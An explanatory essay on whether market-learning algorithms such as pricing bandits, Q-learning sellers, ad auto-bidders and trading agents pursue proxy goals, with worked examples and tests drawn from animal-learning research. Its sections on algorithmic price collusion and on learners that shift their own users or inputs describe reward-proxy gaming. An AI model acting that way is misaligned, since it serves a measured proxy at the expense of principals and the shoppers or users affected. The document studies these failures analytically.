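# Pricing, bidding and trading algorithms that learn in live markets, as evidence about the pursuit of proxy goals

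## Market algorithms that learn by acting, and recommenders tuned on past data

Shops, advertisers and banks leave many small decisions to software, such as what to charge for a phone case this afternoon, what to bid to show someone an advertisement, or how many of a client's shares to sell in the next minute. Much of this software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Some of it learns by recording the results of its choices and shifting towards those that worked better, and it sometimes arrives at strategies that nobody programmed.

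A learning system needs a number to raise. That number is a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for what the principal wants. The principal is the person or firm on whose behalf the algorithm acts. For example, a video site that wants satisfied viewers can count clicks, and a shop that wants a profitable year can count today's profit per visitor. A proxy fails when it rises without more of what the principal wants.

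Recommenders, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products a person sees, are the usual example of the pursuit of proxy goals. A program fitted to past clicks will put sensational headlines on top if they drew clicks before, and it is hard to tell whether it pursues clicks in any interesting sense or merely repeats a pattern in its data. Algorithms that set prices, bid and trade seem a clearer case because some of them act, register the result and act again, though fewer work that way than the term "learning algorithm" suggests.

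### Four systems that act in markets

A bandit algorithm tries options, records the immediate reward of each, and shifts towards the best. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, gave such an algorithm to each of two simulated sellers, with 91 prices from ten cents to a dollar to choose from. After each round, each algorithm received only its own seller's profit as feedback. At Walmart Labs, Ganti, Sustik and colleagues (2018), in *Thompson Sampling for Dynamic Pricing*, used a bandit method called Thompson sampling to set real prices on a large e-commerce site. The method draws a guess about demand at random, favouring guesses that fit the sales so far, and then picks the price that would be best if the guess were right. It brought in more revenue than passive learning, in which a shop keeps re-estimating demand from its sales but never picks a price in order to learn from it.

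Q-learning also works by trial and error, but it estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation, where a bandit estimates only the immediate reward. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning agents in a simulated market. Each chose among 15 prices, given what both had charged in the previous round, and neither started with any information about demand or about the other. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, describes how Alibaba's marketplace Tmall, from July 2018, set real prices for thousands of products partly with deep Q-learning, which estimates the values with a neural network instead of storing them in a table. Tmall used revenue per unique visitor as the proxy because raw revenue swings with traffic. It first trained the system on the past decisions of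 its human pricing specialists, because an untrained system would have lost money on real stock.

An auto-bidder sets an advertiser's bids automatically, which is necessary in practice because thousands of auctions for advertising space clear every second. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies* (Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's auto-bidder, which repeatedly picks a single bid for a campaign. Its reward is the total value of the auctions that the campaign wins. Meta owns the software and chooses the proxy, but the advertiser is the principal because the software spends the advertiser's money on the advertiser's behalf.

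The Canadian bank RBC has run a trading agent called Aiden since 2020. A client wants to buy or sell a certain number of shares within a set time, and Aiden decides how many to trade at each step. According to the trade publication Verdict, the original version uses over 200 inputs and aims to reduce slippage, the gap between the prices it gets and the market's volume-weighted average price over the period, in which larger trades count for more. Doing well against this average is a proxy for what the client wants, which is a good price. According to RBC Borealis' *About Aiden*, the system can "adjust to changing trading conditions in real-time", but a system can do that without learning anything new, because even a frozen policy, a learned strategy that is no longer updated, reacts when its inputs change.

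### A bandit over ten rounds

Suppose a seller can charge a low price or a high one, and measures each day's profit on a scale from 0 to 1. A pricing algorithm tries each price once, then charges whichever has the higher average profit so far, but occasionally picks a price at random.

| Round | Price | Reason | Profit | Average, low price | Average, high price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | first try | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
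| 2 | High | first try | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Low | better average | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Low | better average | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 5 | High | random trial | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 6 | Low | better average | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 7 | High | better average | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 8 | High | better average | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| 9 | High | better average | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 10 | High | better average | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

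In round 11 the algorithm charges the high price, because its average of 0.47 is higher than the low price's 0.44. It would not have done so without the random trial in round 5. The high price had an average of 0.30 after one bad day, so a seller that always chose the price with the better average would have kept charging the low one. Choosing an option that looks worse in order to gain information is called exploration, and choosing the one that looks best is called exploitation.

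Random trials are the crudest way to explore. The basic form of the rule that Hansen and colleagues use adds a bonus of √(2 ln t / n) to each price's average, where t is the number of rounds and n is the number of times the seller has charged that price. It then picks the price with the higher total. In the ten rounds above, the seller charged the high price six times, so it scores 0.47 + 0.88 = 1.35. The seller charged the low price four times, so it scores 0.44 + 1.07 = 1.51. The algorithm therefore picks the low price in round 11, despite its lower average, because it has less evidence about that price.

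Neither rule includes an estimate of how today's price affects tomorrow's profit, or a model of competitors. If a competitor happened to raise its price in round 5, both rules still credit the good result to the seller's own high price.

### Competitive price, monopoly price and profit gain

Two benchmarks help show whether a learned price is high. At the competitive price, no firm can gain in a single round by changing only its own price (economists call this the one-shot Nash equilibrium). The monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit. Any price above the competitive price is supracompetitive.

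In the simulated market of Hansen and colleagues, costs are zero, and a seller's sales equal 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × the rival's price. The competitive benchmark is therefore a price of 0.40, where each seller earns 0.144 a round, and the monopoly benchmark is 0.80, where each earns 0.192. But a seller can gain by undercutting the monopoly price: if it drops to 0.53 while its rival stays at 0.80, it earns about 0.256 and the rival about 0.06.

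Calvano and colleagues measure where a pair of algorithms ends up by its profit gain:

Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π is the average profit per firm once learning has settled, πᴺ is the profit at the competitive price and πᴹ is the profit at the monopoly price. A profit gain of 0 means competition and a gain of 1 means full monopoly. If both of the sellers above charge 0.60, each earns 0.180, and the profit gain is (0.180 − 0.144) / (0.192 − 0.144) = 0.75. That price is only halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices, but it yields three quarters of the available gain because profit rises more slowly near the monopoly price. A profit gain of 0.75 therefore makes the price seem closer to the monopoly price than it is. The profit gain also measures only the outcome, so faulty learning could produce the same figure as a clever strategy.

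### How Q-learning puts a value on the future

Q-learning keeps a table with one cell for every pairing of a situation s and an action a. In the market of Calvano and colleagues the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round, which makes 15 × 15 situations, 15 possible prices in each, and 3,375 cells. After each round the algorithm revises one cell:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

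The left-hand side is the revised estimate of what charging price a in situation s is worth in the long run. The learning rate α is the weight on the newest experience. Calvano and colleagues set it at 0.15 in their main experiment, so each revision keeps 85 per cent of the old estimate. The profit just earned is π, the situation that follows is s′, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest value in the table for any price a′ that the agent could charge there. The discount factor δ, a number below 1, shrinks that future value. At 0.95, a dollar ten rounds away counts for about 60 cents. If δ is 0, later profits don't count, and the cell holds an estimate of the next reward, much as a bandit's average does.

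The extra term can change which price the seller favours when its rival charges 0.80. Suppose the cells for staying at 0.80 and for cutting to 0.53 both hold 3.00, and δ is 0.95. Suppose also that the best value in the table is 3.20 after a round in which both firms charged 0.80, and 2.90 after a round in which this seller undercut. Staying yields 0.192 + 0.95 × 3.20 = 3.232, and cutting yields 0.256 + 0.95 × 2.90 = 3.011. The revised cells are 3.035 for staying and 3.002 for cutting, so the cut has the lower value even though it earns a third more in the current round. A bandit comparing the same two prices would record only the profits, 0.192 for staying and 0.256 for cutting, and move towards the cut. The 3.20 and 2.90 are invented for this example, but in a real run such values have to come from what followed earlier price cuts.

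Filling the table takes a long time. Calvano and colleagues let the agents choose prices entirely at random at first, then reduce the random share so slowly that in the main experiment half of all prices are still random after about 173,000 rounds. At a mid-range setting, the agents needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which would take 24 years at one round every quarter of an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) reports that a newer kind of learning algorithm can settle within 50,000 rounds in the same type of market, which would still take nearly a year and a half at that rate. A firm considering such methods therefore has a strong reason to do most of the training outside the live market.

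### Where the data come from, and how far ahead the system looks

Exploration with real money is expensive, and firms limit it. In May 2025 Google announced a feature that lets its auto-bidder try searches it would normally pass over. In an example from Google's *Expand your universe of conversions with Smart Bidding Exploration* (2025), a mortgage lender that usually bids on "home loan" starts to bid more often on "how to buy a home". To use the feature, the advertiser accepts a weaker target. In the example on Google's help page, *About Smart Bidding Exploration*, a tolerance of 10 per cent lowers a target of 200 per cent return on advertising spending to an effective 180 per cent. Google also tells advertisers there to be prepared for lower returns during the experiment.

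Meta's engineers thought live learning was too dangerous. Korenkevych and colleagues write that even a slightly worse bidding policy could cost millions of dollars within hours. Instead, the engineers added a little random noise to the existing bidding rule, logged what happened, and then trained entirely on the log. Rawat reports that the noise reduced performance by about half a per cent during the two weeks of data collection. *DRIVE* (2026), a paper on bidding methods, describes learning from logs as the dominant approach in auto-bidding, again because learning live can be expensive.

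A system that operates in a market may therefore learn online, from the results of its own actions while in use, or its makers may have tuned it offline, on records of past behaviour. How far into the future its objective counts rewards is a separate matter. Meta's bidder learned from records, yet its objective adds up rewards over the life of a campaign, with a discount factor of 0.9998 per minute, so a reward loses half its weight only after about 58 hours. The pricing bandit explores and learns online, but its objective counts only the next reward.

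| | Looks to the next reward | Looks to a stream of later rewards |
|---|---|---|
| **Learns from records of the past** | A ranker fitted to logged clicks | Meta's auto-bidder (Korenkevych and colleagues) |
| **Learns from its own actions** | A seller's pricing bandit (Ganti and colleagues, live; Hansen and colleagues, simulated) | A Q-learning pricing agent (Calvano and colleagues, simulated); a hotel chain's discount system (Rawat, live) |

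The bottom right-hand cell matters most for arguments about goal pursuit, and live examples are scarce. The clearest in Rawat's survey comes from a Chinese budget hotel chain. In 2015, five of its Shanghai hotels let a learning system recommend an average discount of 10, 20 or 30 per cent at each of ten stages before a night's stay. Every day the system used the latest bookings to update its estimate of the revenue still to come from each choice. It mostly recommended the best discount so far and explored with probability one in ten, never moving more than one step from the current best. Revenue per available room rose by 11.8 per cent against a synthetic comparison built from other hotels. This is far-sighted learning in a live market, but on a very small scale. The system had only three actions, and an ordinary optimiser turned the recommended discount into room allocations.

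Published labels are not always a reliable guide to how a system learns. Rawat presents a bidding system for Alibaba's search advertisements as one that learns online, in contrast to Meta's, but also reports that it was trained in a simulator that replayed auction logs, because placing random bids in the live auction was ruled out.

Firms that log the probability of each action can reweight their records to estimate how an untried policy would have done, and both YouTube and Facebook have relied on such corrections. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026), which tests a bandit that reorders rows of products on a shopping page, calls offline comparison of such algorithms "inherently infeasible" because a log shows rewards only for the actions somebody took, but that is too strong as a general claim. The corrections can still fail when a policy changes how customers behave. Rawat simulated a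 shop whose customers get used to discounts, and used a standard method to rank six discount policies from logs. When the log came from discounts assigned at random, the ranking was useless, with a correlation of −0.04 with the true order. When the log mixed seven earlier pricing policies, the correlation rose to 0.70. The best policy was never to discount, which leads customers to expect full prices, and the random log had hardly any such customers in it. A far-sighted policy changes the situations it meets, and records are a poor guide to those situations unless some earlier policy behaved similarly for long enough to produce them.

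### Recommenders that learn while in use

Not all recommenders belong in the top left-hand cell either. *Billion-Scale Thumbnail Optimization for Uncurated Short-Form Videos via Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes a production system in which a model trained offline proposes a few still images for each video, and a bandit using Thompson sampling learns from live viewers which one to show. The initial experiment covered around 5 per cent of users. On Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, the system in *AIGQ* (2026) suggests search queries, and reinforcement learning updates it every day with click rates as the reward. In a ten-day live comparison, the daily updates raised click rates. Despite the one-day delay, this system still learns from the results of its own actions, and it is much more "online" than Meta's bidder.

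Some recommenders are also trained to optimise for more than the next click. Rawat, drawing on a 2019 paper, describes one of the programs that nominate videos on YouTube. It trained continuously on data less than a day old, some of it from deliberate exploration, and counted rewards over the following four to ten hours. Its best-known modification raised watch time by 0.85 per cent. No test separated the effect of the longer horizon from the rest of the design, so although the system had a longer-term objective, we don't know whether that made its behaviour more far-sighted. *RecoMind* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the horizon. In a test on 40 million users of a video platform, it compared a policy trained on the value of a whole session with a greedy policy that optimised only one step ahead. The session-long policy raised the number of videos watched by 8.85 per cent and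 the number of "long watches" by 15.81 per cent. A long watch was anything of at least ten seconds, which is a loose proxy for satisfaction.

Thus only some recommenders learn offline and only some market algorithms learn online, so a comparison of how the two groups learn would have to go system by system. A more reliable difference is that market algorithms face other firms with money at stake, whose prices and bids may respond to the algorithm's and change what its next action earns.

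### Between a click ranker and an agent that plans

Market learners fall between rankers fitted to past clicks and capable agents that plan. A ranker scores an item by how people treated similar items, and nothing that happens after deployment changes its scores until somebody refits it. A capable planning agent would have a model of how customers and rivals respond, and would use it to compare several courses of action before trying any. The Q-learning price setter has no such model, only 3,375 numbers and a rule for revising them. Yet those numbers estimate the consequences of a price, including later ones. The agent learns them from the results of its own actions, and they can lead it to choose a price that loses money today. The pricing bandit is closer to the ranker, because it also learns from its own actions but doesn't estimate later consequences. Planning with a model is rare among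 the deployed systems that Rawat collects, which exclude games, robots and language models in use. The only one that plans with a learned model controls video compression, and its engineers dropped the planning step after training to make it faster.

Acting in markets does not by itself make such intermediate systems' strategies better evidence of the goal-directed pursuit of a proxy than the failures of recommenders tuned on past data. Much depends on whether the behaviour would change if its effects on the reward changed, and neither the source of the data nor the length of the horizon settles that alone. A bandit can drift to a high price because it draws wrong inferences from its own experiments, and a bidder trained entirely on logs can account for consequences days ahead.

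## What would show that an algorithm pursues a proxy goal

The case for treating market learners as better evidence than recommenders tuned on past data rests on five premises about a strategy that the learner has arrived at:

1. The system found the strategy, and no designer wrote it.
2. The strategy raises the measured reward.
3. It departs from what the principal wanted.
4. It is consequence-sensitive, meaning that it would change if its effects on the reward changed.
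5. It persists, or the system rebuilds it, when rivals or market conditions change.

An algorithm that ranks articles to get clicks can meet the first three conditions. Nobody programs it to favor sensational headlines, those headlines raise clicks, and the site's owners would rather have satisfied readers. Algorithms that learn in markets are better evidence only if they also meet the last two conditions.

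### What each premise needs

To show that a system found its strategy through learning, researchers have to start with what the designers supplied: the code, the starting values, the data and the menu of actions. The Q-learning agents of Calvano and colleagues start uninformed, so any elaborate pricing pattern must come from learning. Tmall's pricing system is harder to judge because it first trained on human specialists' decisions and may have copied a pattern from them. The menu of actions can also produce a strategy by itself. The Shanghai hotel system could move only one step from its best discount, so it would have looked cautious whatever it had learned. Retraining without the human data and with a wider menu would help rule out these explanations.

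Showing that the strategy raises the reward requires ruling out other causes. Profits may rise after a price increase because demand grew or a competitor raised its prices. Randomly turning the strategy on in some periods or regions and off in others would exclude these explanations, provided that the way customers and rivals respond to it in one period or region doesn't affect the results in another.

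Showing that a strategy departs from what the principal wanted requires evidence of the principal's wishes that doesn't come from the proxy, such as a contract, internal documents or a second measurement. An advertiser who pays for sales presumably wants sales that would not have happened without the ad, and an experiment can measure those. The rival explanation is that the strategy gave the principal what it wanted and harmed someone else. It is disputed whether collusion between pricing algorithms is a proxy failure, because the high prices harm shoppers, who aren't the principal.

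Testing for consequence-sensitivity requires changing how the strategy affects the reward and seeing whether the strategy changes in response. The test has to rule out a fixed rule, a habit and a coincidence. Persistence seems easier to observe, because one can wait for a new competitor and look at the prices, but a policy that nobody updates also persists. Together, the two premises imply that a strategy that serves a goal should survive changes that leave its payoff intact and disappear when a change removes the payoff.

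### Goals, habits and thermostats

Psychologists use the term "goal-directed" more strictly than most people do. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) count behaviour as goal-directed only if it reflects knowledge of how the action leads to its outcome and the animal wants that outcome when it chooses. A habit can look the same from outside, but it has been reinforced by past rewards and no longer depends on what the outcome is worth now.

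The outcome-devaluation test distinguishes actions aimed at an outcome from habits. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes an early version in which rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then paired the food with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, so that the rats developed an aversion to it. When the rats returned to the lever, pressing it no longer delivered food. Rats with moderate training pressed less, while rats trained far beyond mastery kept pressing. The experimenter withheld food in this last stage because a rat could otherwise have tasted it and learned afresh that pressing wasn't worthwhile, and a drop in pressing would not have shown that the rat used what it already knew.

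A companion test changes the connection between the action and the outcome, and leaves the outcome as desirable as before. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure of that connection:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If pressing the lever delivers a pellet with probability 0.5 and waiting delivers one with probability 0.1, the difference, ΔP, is 0.4. If the experimenter adds free pellets until waiting is as likely as pressing to deliver one, ΔP falls to zero, and a goal-directed animal presses less.

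Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions look like habits if the outcome doesn't lose enough of its value. Devaluation tests also need controls. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), each mouse took the test twice, once after 45 minutes of access to the flavour it had worked for and once after access to a different flavour, so fullness alone could not explain a difference in pressing.

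By these criteria, Q-learning produces habits. Dolan and Dayan link goal-directed control to model-based learning, which plans with an internal model, and habits to model-free learning, which only stores a value for each action, as Q-learning does. A cell in a Q-learning table might hold the value 3.2 for charging a price of 0.80, but nothing in the table records whether that value came from profit, market share or something else. If the owner stops caring about profit, the value stays at 3.2 until new rewards revise it. A Q-learning agent therefore fails the strict devaluation test however little it has trained, whereas a rat fails only after extensive training. The agent can still adapt slowly through further experience, which is all that consequence-sensitivity requires.

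Correcting disturbances can make a system seem purposeful even if it can't respond to the effects of its own actions. A thermostat turns the heater on when someone opens a window. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep it running as the room got colder, because it can respond only to the temperature, not to how its own action changes it. Similarly, a pricing rule that always returns to its old level after a shock has a feedback loop, but its recovery doesn't show whether the loop is there because it is profitable.

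### The causal definition of an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

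The worked example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. It chooses a side and reaches it with probability 0.75, otherwise slipping to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenter reverses the odds for the cheese, these two figures swap, and a mouse that has had the chance to learn this will choose left. It should also choose left if the original odds for the cheese stay the same and only the effect of its action changes, because the ice has become so slippery that it usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

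The system must have had the chance to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish lasting changes, which the system can discover over many repetitions, from changes to a single episode after learning has finished. Only a lasting change shows whether the learner adapts, because in a single changed episode the system follows the policy it has already learned.

Whether an algorithm counts as an agent also depends on where the investigator draws the boundary of the system. A thermostat alone is not an agent, but a thermostat together with its designers is one, because the designers would have built something else if they had known the heater was rewired. Kenton and colleagues likewise treat the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. So a pricing policy that a firm trains in a simulator and then freezes is not an agent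 while in use, but a ranker that a firm refits every night can be one if the refitting counts as part of the system.

The definition also gives a way to tell an ultimate aim from a means. Suppose an auto-bidder pursues clicks, perhaps only because they lead to sales. An experimenter could stop clicks from affecting sales and let the bidder learn about the change. Clicks are an ultimate aim if the bidder still shifts its bids towards whatever draws them, and were a means to sales if it stops.

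One weakness of the procedure is that its result depends on which quantities the investigator includes in the model. If profit is left out, the procedure will label whatever feeds directly into profit as the aim. Another weakness is that the proof that the procedure works assumes agents don't exploit their own policy's influence on another agent's policy. This matters especially for competing sellers, because the threat of a price war deters a rival through that influence.

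### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no definition with a score. A system pursues a goal, on their account, to the extent that the goal helps to predict its behaviour. They take a candidate goal and construct a family of model policies that pursue it with different degrees of competence and are otherwise as random as possible. They then pick the model that best predicts what the system does, and measure its advantage over random guessing. For a single decision the score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is

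MEG = max E[ln p(action) − ln(1 / number of actions)]

where p(action) is the probability that a model policy gives to the system's actual choice, E is the average over those choices, and the maximum is over the family of models. A mouse that walks towards visible cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 = 0.19. One that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores zero. Any system scores zero for a goal that it cannot affect.

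MacDermott and colleagues measured goal-directedness in a small simulated world with a cliff. When they made the goal easier by enlarging the target from one square to three, an optimal policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8. Many more policies now did well, so success was weaker evidence of optimisation. For the same reason, high profits are weak evidence of optimisation in a market where almost any price is profitable.

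Computing the score requires running other policies in the same environment, so observed behaviour alone is not enough. This is much harder in a shop than in a simulation. If the investigator allows goals about the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the top score for doing exactly what it does, so saying that a seller "aims to charge 0.80" does not explain its behaviour. The basic score also does not distinguish pursuing a goal from working against it. Suppose a seller in the market of Hansen and colleagues can charge only 0.53 or 0.80, and its rival charges 0.80. A seller that always undercuts and one that never does both score 0.69 for current profit, because current profit predicts their choices equally well, even though the second gives up profit in every round. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple correction that makes the score negative for a policy that does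 worse than chance.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any measure of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that heads for a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and its behaviour fits all three. They also imagine two mice competing for the same cheese. If one walks away, it could be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell, and the other's best move depends on which. Each mouse's policy then depends on the other's, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. Sellers face the same problem when a competitor raises its price, which could be an invitation to follow or the result of a bad estimate of demand.

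This is a good objection to measuring how goal-directed a pricing algorithm is with a single number. It has less force against an experiment that changes one specified effect and records whether prices move. But the experimenter still has to name the candidate goal and its alternatives in advance, and "profit" is too vague if the alternatives include this round's profit, profit over a year and profit relative to a rival.

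### Three tests for a market algorithm

The forced-deviation test examines a learned policy. An experimenter lets two pricing agents train until their prices settle, stops the learning, makes one agent cut its price for a round, and watches how both respond. If the other agent responds with a low price, both later return to the high price, and the cut loses money over the whole episode, then a threat of retaliation supports the high price. Calvano and colleagues found this pattern in their simulations. If the other agent doesn't react, or if the cut is profitable, the high price needs a different explanation. The test changes only a single episode after learning has stopped, so it shows what the policy does but not why the agent learned it.

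Changing the reward addresses the second question. The experimenter gives the agent a different reward and lets it learn again, while a control group retrains on the old reward, because retraining alone can change prices. To test for a suspected price-war strategy, the experimenter can set the discount factor to zero, so that the agent values only immediate profit. The threat of a future price war then no longer deters the agent from cutting its price, and a high price that depended on that threat should fall. If the price stays high, something other than far-sighted pursuit of profit is keeping it there.

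A failure to respond to a changed reward needs to be interpreted as carefully here as in the animal experiments. The new reward must make a different price better, and the agent must be able to discover this. An agent that has almost stopped trying prices at random may never try the price that is now best. If the agent plans with a model, the experimenter can also follow the rat experiment more closely by changing the reward without allowing any new learning, and the agent should then change its behaviour at once.

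Replacing an agent's rival tests whether its pursuit of a goal persists. The experimenter pairs the trained agent with a new rival, such as an agent from a separate training run or a program that always undercuts, first with learning off and then with learning on. A profit-seeking agent should abandon the monopoly price against an undercutter that ignores threats, because it would lose its customers, and should rebuild the high price with a rival that responds to threats. An agent that charges the same high price against every rival is following a fixed rule, while one that sustains high prices only with its original rival may have learned little beyond that rival's particular behavior.

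The equivalent experiments for an auto-bidder are to override some of its bids at random, reward it for incremental sales instead of all recorded sales, and change the competing bidders. These experiments are easy to run in a simulation. An outsider can seldom run them in a live market and has to look for similar events instead, such as a competitor entering or a platform changing its fees.

### When a learner changes its own users

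A recommender can become more accurate by predicting its users better or by making them more predictable. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learner comes to do the second. The paper defines auto-induced distributional shift as any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. An incentive to cause such a shift is present if the shift would improve performance. The incentive is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would learn to cause the shift more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it does cause the shift more often than chance.

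They built two very simple environments as tests. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses its randomness in the next round and becomes easy to predict. In the other environment, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

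| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −0.5 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. Constant cooperation yields 0 a round and constant defection yields −0.5. The agent's discount factor was zero, so it was supposed to defect, and it failed the test if it mostly cooperated.

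Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests. The experimenters then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the learners often failed both tests, although each still learned only from its immediate loss or reward. One reason was that the selection step compared learners after several rounds, so it favored those that had accepted worse results early and were doing better by then.

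However, failures also occurred when selection took place after every round, where this explanation doesn't apply. Krueger and colleagues suspected that a correlation was responsible, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards that the current move did not cause. To check, they ran plain Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no selection. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It gave up immediate reward and did better in the long run, as a patient agent would, even though its learning rule put no weight on later rewards.

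In a simulated news recommender, showing an article increased a user's interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, and it also changed the users' interests and the mix of users faster. A more accurate recommender might change its users more however it was trained, so the two methods should be compared at equal accuracy. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused larger shifts than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and it caused smaller shifts when accuracy was low. The influence of articles on users was built into the simulation, so the results don't show how strongly real news feeds change their readers.

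As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through copies of the environment, so that the next learner to arrive got the benefits of the previous one's sacrifice. This brought failures close to the ordinary level in the two simple tests, with some exceptions, but did not work well in the recommender.

In 2021 Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed removing the incentive by rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of actual clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user. Kenton and colleagues found that the system as a whole could still influence users in a goal-directed way, because engineers usually fit such a model to past data about users. If users began to react differently to recommendations, the data would change, then the model, and then the recommender's policy. The proposal may work if the predictions come from a procedure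 that doesn't depend on those reactions.

Offline tuning doesn't guarantee that a recommender is insensitive to its long-run effects, which matters when comparing it with algorithms that learn in live markets. Suppose a firm fits ten versions of a ranker to old logs, runs them for three months, and keeps the one with the most clicks. Each version learned only from past data, but choosing among them resembles population-based training and could favour a version that makes its users easier to please with low-quality content.

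### A price-matching rule and a lucky bandit

Two imaginary sellers help test whether the premises pick out the right cases. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that makes a seller in the market of Hansen and colleagues start at a price of 0.80 and then always charge what its rival charged in the previous round. If the rival cuts its price to 0.53, it earns 0.256 instead of 0.192 for one round. The seller then matches the cut, and both earn about 0.171 a round. Three such rounds wipe out the rival's gain, and after that it is worse off than if it had never cut.

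In a forced-deviation test, this matching rule would look like a punishment strategy, and it would persist with any rival. Yet it is poor evidence that an algorithm pursues profit, because a programmer wrote it and it has no reward for an experimenter to change. If matching began to lose money, the rule would keep matching until the programmer replaced it. By Kenton and colleagues' definition, the rule and the programmer together may well be an agent, but then the goal-directedness comes from the firm. A study that finds retaliation and persistence therefore also needs evidence that the strategy depends on its payoff.

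Now suppose that a bandit and its rival both usually charge 0.40, and that the bandit happens to try 0.80 in the same rounds as its rival does. The bandit's profits in the four possible cases are:

| | Rival charges 0.40 | Rival charges 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bandit charges 0.40** | 0.144 | 0.240 |
| **Bandit charges 0.80** | 0 | 0.192 |

The bandit's data come only from the top left and bottom right cells. It records 0.144 for the low price and 0.192 for the high one, so it moves to the high price. But with the rival at 0.80, it would have earned more by staying at 0.40.

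This bandit satisfies more of the premises than the price-matching rule. No designer wrote the high price into it, and its recorded profit did rise. It would also pass a simple version of the change-the-reward test, since a large enough penalty on high prices would bring its price down. It responds to the rewards it records, but those rewards are misleading about the effect of its own price. To expose the error, an experimenter has to break the link between the two sellers' prices, much as free pellets break the link between pressing a lever and getting food. If the rival charges 0.40 or 0.80 with equal probability whatever the bandit does, the low price earns 0.192 on average and the high price 0.096, so a bandit that keeps exploring will return to the low price. Forcing the bandit to cut its price would also expose the error, because undercutting a rival at 0.80 is profitable, and a rival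 bandit of the same kind doesn't observe the cut and has no policy for responding to it.

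## Ad bidders that earn credit for sales that would have happened anyway

When a sale follows an ad, an auto-bidder can attribute the sale to the ad even if the buyer would have bought anyway. A pricing bandit makes a similar mistake when it attributes the effect of a rival's price to its own. Large experiments have measured the gap between recorded sales and incremental sales, which are those that would not have happened without the ad.

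### From a target to a bid

The advertiser gives an auto-bidder a goal and some limits, and the software works out the individual bids. According to *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (2024), a survey of the field, the oldest auto-bidders are designed to get as many clicks as possible within a daily budget. Newer ones are designed to get as many sales or sign-ups as possible at a target average cost, or to reach a target return on spending, which accounts for how much each sale is worth.

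When a web page or app has a space to fill, the bidder starts from a prediction p, the probability that this person will buy after seeing the ad. It multiplies p by the target cost per sale, t, and by a scaling factor, μ. *Model Monotonicity in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) gives the rule as:

bid = μ × t × p

If the advertiser states what a sale is worth instead of a target cost, that value replaces t. The prediction varies by person, while one μ applies to the whole campaign. *Vulnerabilities of Single-Round Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2022) describes the same split between the platform's predictions and a uniform factor that comes from the advertiser's target. The bidder can adjust the overall level of its bids during the campaign. *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025) explains that the rest of a campaign has to compensate for earlier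 spending above or below target.

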